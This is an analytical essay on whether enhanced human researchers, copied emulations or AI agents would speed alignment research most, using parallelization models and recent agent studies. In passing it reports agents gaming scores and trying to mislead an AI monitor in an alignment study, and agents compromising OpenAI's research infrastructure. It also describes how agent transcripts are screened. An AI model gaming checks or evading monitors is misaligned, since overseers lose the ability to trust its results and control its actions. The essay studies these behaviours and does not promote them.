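Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team for general AI, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in December 2025, "We have a lot of ideas, we know what we need to do." He finds putting them into practice harder. The company produces one set of model weights that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else, so it can make only a few safety changes at a time. Neither smarter humans nor copied minds would do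 much about that, because a thousand copied researchers would be waiting to change the same model.

MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organizations had too few senior people to supervise the juniors who wanted to join. The organizations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Most of the technical organizations expected that within two years they would value people who start new agendas more, as AI takes over routine experiments. Copying would help these organizations, because copies of one emulated senior researcher could supervise juniors in many places at once.

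Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, places the bottleneck earlier in the research process, in turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. He wants funders to stop paying for implementation capacity, roughly the opposite of Shah's advice. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper on automated alignment research, blames institutions that lack the capacity to use more research well.

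This disagreement comes partly from people describing different jobs. Shah is trying to improve a product that exists, while Soares is worried about a mind far beyond anything researchers have studied. It is unclear whether success at the first job is much evidence about the second. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but argues that this tells us little about the difficult parts. A commenter replied that it is some evidence, because pessimists had predicted ruthless optimizers and the AI systems that companies built turned out much more humanlike.

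### Einstein, Grothendieck and working alone

Soares's examples of serial work are general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, and both fit his description in some ways. Einstein had the starting idea in 1907, when he realized that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight, and published the final equations in November 1915. Nobody else had framed the problem as he did, and a hundred ordinary physicists might well have failed to.

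But Einstein had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who in 1912 introduced him to the geometry he needed, which mathematicians had been developing since the 1850s. David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the time, heard Einstein lecture on the problem in the summer of 1915 and submitted closely related equations the same week that Einstein finished. Historians still argue about how complete Hilbert's first version was. But at least the last step seems to have been within reach of other very able people once Einstein had posed the problem.

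Einstein also spent two of those years defending a wrong version, having convinced himself that equations of the right kind were impossible. His 1913 theory predicted that Mercury's orbit would shift by 18 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allowed, but astronomers had measured an excess of about 43. He kept the theory anyway. When his 1915 equations gave 43, he knew they were right. Alignment theorists have no such measurement to check their theories against, so a person as able as Einstein could hold a wrong theory of alignment for much longer.

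Grothendieck was less solitary than he is reputed to be. He did much of his greatest work in the 1960s in a seminar near Paris, where students wrote up parts of the theory. Jean Dieudonné helped him write the foundational volumes, and Jean-Pierre Serre sent him problems and criticism. One aim was to prove André Weil's conjectures. Bernard Dwork proved the first of them in 1960 without Grothendieck's foundations, but Grothendieck's student Pierre Deligne used those foundations to prove the last in 1973. Grothendieck had worked alone as a young man in Montpellier, where he rebuilt the theory of integration and then learned that Henri Lebesgue had done it more than forty years earlier.

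Both cases support the claim that some problems take a rare person many years. Neither shows that alignment is such a problem, and people remember these two partly because they are exceptional. In the organization Grothendieck built, he set the direction and many capable people worked out the details, which suggests that a project could combine rare insight with headcount.

### Discoveries that several people made at once

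Sociologists have argued that ideas arrive when a field is ready for them, citing cases where several people independently made the same discovery. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such inventions and discoveries. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Merton, 1961) examines 264 cases, 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. Merton thought geniuses still mattered, because each did the work of many others. By his count, Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 discoveries that other people also made.

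The historian Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to blindfolded people picking apples, where some apples get several hands and others none. In that model, if on average *μ* people find each idea independently, the share of ideas that exactly *k* people find is

*P*(*k*) = e^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* / *k*!

The ratio of threefold to twofold discoveries is then *μ*/3. Merton's counts give 51/179, or 0.28, so *μ* is about 0.85, which implies that 36% of the available ideas had one discoverer, 21% had several and 43% had none. With twice as many researchers, *μ* would be 1.7 and only 18% would go undiscovered, so on this model copying would be a very good way to find ideas.

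The estimate is crude because Merton collected cases that came to his attention, and two people who "discover the same thing" often turn out to have discovered related but different things. More basically, the model describes only ideas that people of the time were able to find. If an idea is beyond everyone, its *μ* is zero and stays zero even with a thousand times as many researchers. Such ideas never appear in anyone's list, so the record of repeated discoveries can't show how many there are.

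Deep concepts aren't always the work of one mind. After mathematicians had tried for two thousand years to prove Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky all worked out geometries without it in the early nineteenth century. In 1936 Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post each published an exact definition of what a mechanical procedure can compute. The three definitions turned out to be equivalent, which helped convince logicians that they were right. Alignment theorists want similarly exact definitions of ideas like "goal".

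Alignment itself offers mixed evidence. Within weeks of each other in 2023, two groups published the same technique for splitting a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. But Soares observes almost no overlap among leading theorists such as Yudkowsky and Christiano, who each work in their own direction. He finds this discouraging because they don't speed one another up. Under Price's model, though, so little duplication means that theorists have explored little of the field, and that more of them would mostly find new directions.

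### Attempts to divide theory

If every research direction would take 30 years to succeed, adding visionaries to pursue new ones wouldn't help meet an earlier deadline. Soares has tried and failed to get several lead researchers to finish one direction sooner by working on it together. He thinks assistants and operational support could make one visionary perhaps twice as fast.

Variation between paths would change that. Suppose the paths take 30 years on average, with a standard deviation of 8 years. The quickest of ten would take about 18 years, and the quickest of a hundred about 10. But copies of one researcher would mostly follow the same path, so the number of independent attempts depends on how many different researchers are copied.

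Mathematicians have made the most serious attempts to divide theoretical work among many people. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of a theorem about unavoidable patterns in large grids. According to Gowers and Michael Nielsen, in *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009), 27 people made about 800 substantive comments over 37 days and had the core of a proof. Several similar projects later stalled.

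In a clearer example, from work on prime numbers, individuals made the main advances and a group was very good at building on them. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked in obscurity for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Within months, a group organized by Terence Tao cut the figure to 4,680 by improving each part of Zhang's argument. James Maynard then reached 600 with a different idea, which Tao had found independently at about the same time. The group used that idea to reach 246.

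The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra. Daniel Gorenstein set out a plan in 1972, and about a hundred mathematicians produced more than 10,000 pages of proof. He announced in the early 1980s that they had finished, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004 with another 1,200 pages. It helped that everyone knew what would count as a proof, but a mistake could still go uncorrected for two decades.

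A hundred mathematicians can each take a case of a theorem, but alignment theory is harder to divide because people haven't agreed on the statements to prove. Theorists who are still deciding what "goal" should mean can't easily hand one another finished pieces. Soares's allies expect that once someone finds the right framework, very large numbers of engineers could work on the rest.

### When nobody can tell which proposals are good

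*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* divides research tasks into crisp ones, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. On some fuzzy tasks people's judgement is systematically wrong, so gathering more opinions helps little. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. They kept believing in it without good evidence until the Michelson–Morley experiment and then special relativity forced them to stop. Iteration usually corrects such errors in physics, less reliably in psychology, and perhaps too late in alignment.

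A good idea can also go unrecognized. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored them until three botanists reported similar results in 1900. More researchers like Mendel would have produced more papers that biologists ignored. Two of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly said that in machine learning, AI systems produce ideas easily and the difficult part is telling good ones from bad.

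The breeders' formula used earlier for embryos gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If reviewers choose the best-looking of *n* proposals, the chosen one is better than average by *i* × *r* standard deviations of quality, where *i* is again the selection intensity and *r* is now the correlation between the reviewers' ranking and the proposals' real quality.

| Proposals to choose from | Judgement poor (*r* = 0.1) | Judgement fair (*r* = 0.3) | Judgement good (*r* = 0.6) |
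|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.9 |

Good reviewers choosing among 10 proposals do nearly as well as fair reviewers choosing among 1,000. The table assumes that quality follows a normal curve. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, as another interviewee believed, extra proposals help more than the table shows, provided that reviewers recognize the rare good one. Leike's suggestion that AI systems could make up for poor taste by trying many things and filtering the results also depends on how well the filter identifies good results.

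Copies could also review. If each reviewer has accuracy *r* and the reviewers' judgements correlate at *ρ*, averaging a very large number of them raises accuracy to *r*/√*ρ*. Fair reviewers (*r* = 0.3) who are copies of one person might correlate at 0.5, which would limit them to 0.42, while separate people who correlate at 0.2 could reach 0.67. An enhanced cohort would raise *r* if its members judged better as well as thinking faster, but the evidence on intelligence and bias leaves this in doubt.

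One argument against relying on AIs to do alignment research is that, for several reasons, their errors would be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Emulations and enhanced people would avoid some of these problems but have others.

| Why errors get harder to catch | Copied emulations | Enhanced cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers | Mostly avoided, unless the project keeps the copies whose work reviewers like best | Mostly avoided |
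| Mistakes don't resemble human ones | Avoided if the emulation is faithful | Mostly avoided |
| Researchers share the same errors | Severe among copies of one person | Milder, but shared schooling could matter |
| Reviewers face too much research | Severe | Mild, because the cohort is small |
| Reviewers can't follow the argument | Mild at first, worse after subjective decades | Likely, since the cohort exists to go further than other people |

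Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it, which people can do even when they can't check the research directly. Emulations are clearly easier to evaluate this way than enhanced people. Colleagues may have known the scanned person for decades, and engineers could give the same saved mind hundreds of solved problems and count how often it was confident and wrong. Enhanced people could take similar tests, but supervisors couldn't restart them from a saved state. Good results from either group might not carry over to alignment.

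### Observations that would separate the positions

Some evidence could arrive before either route exists.

- AI tools are increasing the amount of coding and experimenting that each researcher can do. If alignment is hours-limited, progress on hard tasks without clear criteria should pick up along with progress on audits. If only the measurable results improve, something other than hours is missing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers only problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, so it can't settle this.
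- Before a company trains a new model, its researchers could write down which existing fixes will still work on it. Accurate forecasts over several generations would support Christiano. Frequent surprises, especially after a jump in ability, would support the one-shot argument.
- If separate theorists began to reach the same concepts independently, as Church, Turing and Post did, it would suggest that the field is ready for those ideas and that more people would find them sooner. Continued scatter among theorists, with no idea that outsiders adopt, would fit the view that the right concepts are still out of reach.
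- Researchers could plant serious flaws in safety arguments and ask reviewers of differing ability to find them in differing amounts of time. If extra time finds the flaws, fast emulations would help with checking. If only the ablest reviewers find them, however long the others take, an enhanced cohort looks better. This test would be cheap to run with today's reviewers, although it can use only flaws that somebody already knows how to spot.

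## What fast, copied AI researchers have achieved so far

Nobody has emulated a human researcher's mind, but companies already run AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps, writing code and running experiments. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, day and night, so the agents' achievements are a partial test of how much speed and copying would help.

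The test is only partial because an agent's abilities are very uneven, while an emulation would have roughly the same mix of strengths as the person it copied. In 2026, one model disproved a conjecture from 1931, while agents running on another model gave up on their research questions with more than half their budget unspent.

AI researchers' motives are also less certain, because they come from training and not from a known person. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down its training system.

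Instances of one model also make the same mistakes, as copies of one person would. The main worry in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is that human reviewers may miss these shared mistakes too.

### Ten failures with a score

The most direct evidence on alignment comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of misbehavior, one at a time, out of open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have.

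| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it privately "knows" to be false when under pressure |
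| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Then five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed training methods, wrote up each one before seeing its results, and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. Each model trained for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program then scored it. The agents posted their results and code to a shared forum so they could build on one another's work.

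Anthropic's researchers used three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each one, they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If any benchmark failed to improve, the whole score was zero. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

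According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced misbehavior in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool for automated audits.

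### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Anthropic's team implemented and scored them.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and on average the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. In Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%, but the researchers' figure is an average of six people's methods. The agents led the best human method by only 20%.

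Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit a method without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try again. The agents' result for each failure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how well that method works.

The breeders' formula puts the best of 150 random draws about 2.6 SDs above the mean on average, and the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, 1.0 SD above it. So if the agents' ideas had been no better on average than the researchers', and just as varied, their best would still have scored about 1.6 SDs higher because there were more of them.

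The result still matters because speed and copying supply extra tries. Those tries were also cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for one person working eight hours. The result suggests a division of labor in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

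The study also shows how experiments limit speed. Five agents shared 150 methods over 48 hours, so each had at most about 1.6 hours per method, and training took half an hour of that. If each agent tested one method at a time, infinitely fast thinking would have made the search only about three times faster.

AI researchers had a similar lead over humans in an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), on using a weak model to train a stronger one. According to Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance normally lost with a weak teacher, in five days and for about $18,000. Human researchers recovered 23% in seven days. That task also had a numerical score to improve.

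### Whether the agents needed new ideas

Progress on these tasks seems to be limited by hours of work. The researchers chose them partly because the slow cycle of proposing, testing and checking methods takes so much human time. The agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of answers with the better one marked.

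Anthropic's agents reached similar scores in 30 searches that each started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas to start from made no difference. If a shortage of ideas had limited the agents, starting from the idea of someone who had published on the subject should have raised their scores.

The agents also did well without exploring widely. Their methods became slightly less varied over time while their scores kept rising, which is mildly reassuring about copying. In a test on sycophancy, they closed 23.3% of the gap with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, so a good part of their success seems to have come from reading one another's results. But each figure comes from a single run.

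In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. On the Petri audit, the novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Variety may therefore matter more for how a method performs outside its benchmarks than for its benchmark score.

These results are weak evidence about any part of alignment that is limited by insight, since the study covers only failures that people can already measure. Anthropic's researchers add that some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each test slow and give the agents far fewer tries. They worry that alignment would then progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

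The researchers also tried something closer to the eventual goal of having AI align a more capable successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the early version's score on a Petri audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, which covers only the ten failures, so the gap in overall alignment between the two versions may be larger.

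### When there is no score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that don't come with a score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how well people can control the personas that a language model adopts, which is close to alignment. The other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, rented chips and internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

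The two agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those the human authors had considered, and abandoned them after small, weak tests. The one working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They ended with negative results that their evidence couldn't support, and never fundamentally changed direction.

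AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers weren't good enough, and pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised. One agent tried six signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. Its AI reviewer and the human author both objected to that inference. The agent responded to this kind of criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

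More hours probably would not have made either paper succeed, because both agents finished with over half of their usage budget left. They lacked a sense of what would count as an answer and when to start again. An emulation of one of the human authors, running at five times human speed, would have experienced a month in those six days and would presumably have known better how to use the time.

The study has weaknesses. It covers two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and had already answered the questions in their own way. Agents are also improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports on a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce published results from the original code and data. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Still, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated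 one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

### Agents inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, although OpenAI also had much more computing power than before.

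People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Planning is a tiny part of what the agents produce, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

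If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human research labor. Progress would then be 1.3 times as fast with a parallelization exponent of 0.2, 1.8 times as fast with 0.4, and 2.7 times as fast with 0.7. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

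Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to figures Anthropic published in September, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. People and Claude collaborate on most of the rest, and Claude does none of the work fully autonomously. These figures measure Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research is going.

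At the two companies, AI does a large amount of the work but still needs human direction, including supervision. Anthropic screens every action its agents take. Its automated checks flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people look at about 50 of them.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Agents have done better on some very hard problems in mathematics, where they don't need anyone's judgement to know whether they have succeeded. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

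Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2, and the other four models solved none. Astra's total rises to 5 if we count a solution that went over the limit and further attempts, most with larger budgets.

| Problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Distinct arguments | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
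| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | 1 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | 3 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | 3 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | 1 | $617 |

Problem 1, the conjecture from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of *n* members is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra found that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^*n* as one likes.

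Repeated attempts added less than the rise from 2 to 5 solved problems suggests. Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count the solution because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so extra tries probably helped, although both solutions also cost more than $300. It solved the two original problems in every attempt. It also made 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures and solved none.

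These results bear on the test-theory model described earlier, in which enough fresh attempts make up for any lack of ability. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it solved. If all 61 problems had been equally hard, with a success rate of 14 in 192, the chance of Astra failing all 172 attempts on the other 56 would be about two in a million. Most of the problems are clearly much harder for Astra than the five it solved.

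The 56 problems may still be solvable. Zero successes in 172 attempts is compatible with an average chance of 1% per attempt, and at that rate 81 independent attempts would solve a problem more often than not. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or roughly $1,100 each, so making 81 attempts on each of the 56 would cost about $5 million. Adamczewski and Bloom would like to see a systematic study of how solutions increase with budget and number of attempts.

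After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that Astra's 12 solutions to problems 1, 74 and 126 contained seven distinct arguments, so five solutions repeated an argument that another copy had found. Identical copies can therefore find different arguments, at least when each starts from scratch.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 proofs. At least 12 conjectures that Astra had not solved in Epoch's tests were therefore solved within about two months. It is unclear from the count whether a more able model or many more attempts made the difference.

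Some of this work seems to involve real insight. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics no one had successfully applied to the problem, and within days mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems. Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious about novelty in general, because many solutions to open problems combine existing ideas, and experts can take a long time to tell which ideas are new.

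Mathematicians have a great advantage over alignment researchers because a computer can check their proofs. Most of Astra's attempts failed, but nobody had to read the failures to find the few that worked. Even in mathematics, preparing a proof for a computer to check can take a lot of work. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's proof about the distances between points in a plane took 18 pages, and the version that a computer could check took 1.2 million lines.

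The benchmark also doesn't measure the ability to choose problems. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. The same is probably true of alignment theory.

### What emulated people would add

AI agents already supply more hours of work than any plausible emulation project could. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. Running around the clock, they work as many hours as about 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks. In a sample week in July, 12% of the computing power that AI used for research and development went to safety. If the agents were divided in the same way, those working on safety put in as many hours as about 15,000 people.

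An emulation running continuously at five times human speed would work as many hours as 21 people. Matching those 15,000 would take about 720 emulations and, at 20,000 chips each, more than 14 million chips. By the estimates used earlier, a subjective hour from an emulation would cost about $8,000, compared with about $4 for an hour from one of Anthropic's alignment agents. There is little reason to build emulations for tasks that have a reliable score.

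Agent hours and researcher hours aren't equal in value, though, and emulations might do well at the work agents do badly. A good researcher can often tell when a result is too weak to publish, a question needs reframing, or a year's work has reached a dead end. In Anthropic's alignment study, each agent started a new session for every method and relied on a notes file to remember what it had tried. An emulation that could form memories would learn from its failures as people do, over subjective years.

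Emulations would also have different motives from AI agents. Anthropic's researchers monitored 1,601 attempts in the alignment study and caught cheating in 39. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one of them called "just a lottery" in its reasoning. Others imitated the format of the benchmarks or tried to mislead the monitor. People cheat too, but a project could choose to emulate people with a long record of honesty. Teamwork may also make AI agents less trustworthy, since Anthropic found in another study that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

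An emulated expert would be a more independent judge of AI research than another AI with similar training, because its mistakes would probably differ from those of the AI that did the research. Reviewing such research could be the most useful job for a small number of emulations. OpenAI's agents still depend on people to steer them, and an emulation running at five times human speed could review more of the agents' work in a day than a person could.

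The advantage of human emulations over AI agents depends on how soon the agents acquire better judgement. If agents learn to choose questions and recognize dead ends as well as the best living researchers, emulations will mainly offer more trustworthy motives and different blind spots, both of which would still be useful for checking the agents' work.

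## Smarter cohort against faster copies: the calculation

To compare an enhanced cohort with copied emulations, we need a rule that converts ability, speed and headcount into progress. The simplest rule multiplies their effects:

progress = *m*^*d* × *s* × *N*^*λ*.

Here *d* is how many SDs the researchers are above today's, *m* is the factor by which each SD multiplies a researcher's output, *s* is the speed-up, *N* is the number of researchers and *λ* is the parallelization exponent. The exponent doesn't apply to speed because a faster mind doesn't have to divide its work or catch up on anyone else's.

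Suppose one project has 1,000 enhanced researchers. Another has scanned 1,000 of today's researchers and runs 100 copies of each at 10 times normal speed. An exponent of 0.5 is roughly midway between the published average of 0.2 and the 0.7 that might apply to equally able copies. At that exponent, 100 times the headcount gives 10 times the progress. The speed-up gives another factor of 10, so the emulations make progress 100 times as fast as 1,000 ordinary researchers.

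The cohort matches the copies when *m*^*d* is 100. If its members are 4 SDs above today's researchers, each SD has to multiply output by 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. At 6 SDs, each has to multiply it by about 2.2.

### How far ahead the cohort would be

Gains of 4 and 6 SDs are ambitious. If today's researchers average 3 SDs above the population mean, a gain of 4 puts the cohort at Benson-Tilsen's target of 7, and a gain of 6 puts it at 9, beyond what he wants. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that in a profession of 2 million people, someone 7 SDs above the median would be the best across 400,000 Earths. Human variation probably reaches its limit somewhere between 7 and 9 SDs, at least without aggressive genetic engineering.

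The cohort calculated earlier, from parents at 3 SDs and Benson-Tilsen's rate of gain, averages only 4.8 SDs. That is 1.8 SDs above today's researchers, so each SD would have to multiply output by almost 13 to match the emulations.

A copying project could also narrow the gap by copying only very able people. If all its copies came from people at 5 SDs, a cohort at 7 would be only 2 SDs ahead and would need a factor of 10 per SD. The copies would be less varied, though, since so few people are that able.

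### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows how the break-even factor varies. The general formula is (*s* × *c*^*λ*)^(1/*d*), where *c* is the number of copies of each original.

| Assumption | Emulations' lead over 1,000 ordinary researchers | Break-even, cohort +1.8 SDs | Break-even, cohort +4 SDs | Break-even, cohort +6 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 copies at 10×, exponent 0.5 | 100 | 13 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
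| Exponent 0.2 | 25 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Exponent 0.7 | 250 | 22 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 copy at 1,000× | 1,000 | 46 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 copy at 1,000×, a tenth of the work waits | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 copies at 10×, a tenth of the work waits | 53 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 copy at 5× | 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Extra ability counts as extra headcount | 100 | 170 | 10 | 4.6 |

Ignoring memory, a hundred copies at 10× use the same computing power as one copy at 1,000×. The single copy works 1,000 times faster if none of its work has to wait on the outside world. If a tenth of the work has to wait, Amdahl's law cuts the speed-up to about 10, and the cohort breaks even at 1.8 or 1.5.

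So an owner who expects some waiting should split the hardware between speed and copies. If each copy can run its own experiments and a share *f* of the work waits, the best speed-up is

*s* = (1 − *λ*)(1 − *f*) / (*λ* × *f*).

With an exponent of 0.5, this means adding speed until the emulations spend half their calendar time waiting. If waiting makes up a tenth of the work, the best speed-up is 9, with 111 copies of each original, so the starting assumption of 100 copies at 10× was close to the best. If waiting makes up only 1%, the best speed-up is about 99, with ten copies, and the lead is about 160.

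Hardware is a bigger problem than waiting. By the memo's estimate of about 20,000 H100s per emulation, 100,000 copies would need 2 billion chips, and even then the copies would run at only about five times human speed. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which estimates how fast AI would improve once it automated its own research, projected that a leading AI company would have about 10 million H100 equivalents in 2027.

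Twice that many chips could run one copy of each of the 1,000 originals at 5×, at a cost of about $350 billion a year. The emulations' lead would be a factor of 5 instead of 100, and a cohort 4 SDs ahead would win if each SD multiplied output by more than 1.5. Even the modest cohort, 1.8 SDs ahead, would come fairly close to winning, since it would need a multiplier of 2.4. The starting case therefore greatly overstates emulation's advantage unless chips or emulation software improve enormously.

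The rule is also kind to the cohort, because it lets extra ability escape the parallelization exponent. If an enhanced researcher's extra papers overlap with other people's work as much as a new colleague's papers would, then ability belongs inside the exponent:

progress = *s* × (*m*^*d* × *N*)^*λ*.

The break-even factors rise to 10 and 4.6. Someone who thinks alignment is limited by hours of work should probably prefer this version, since on that view a genius is mainly someone who gets through a lot of work. The original version suits the view that able people do work others would not have done.

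### What the studies of output support

The studies of gifted people and mathematicians gave factors of about 1.3 to 2.7 per SD, with 2 as a working figure. At a factor of 2, a cohort 4 SDs ahead works 16 times as fast as ordinary researchers, and a cohort 6 SDs ahead works 64 times as fast. The emulations in the starting case run at 100 times ordinary speed, which is about six times as fast as the first cohort but only about 1.6 times as fast as the second. Even at 2.7, the top of the range, a cohort 4 SDs ahead works at 53 times ordinary speed, a little over half the emulations' speed.

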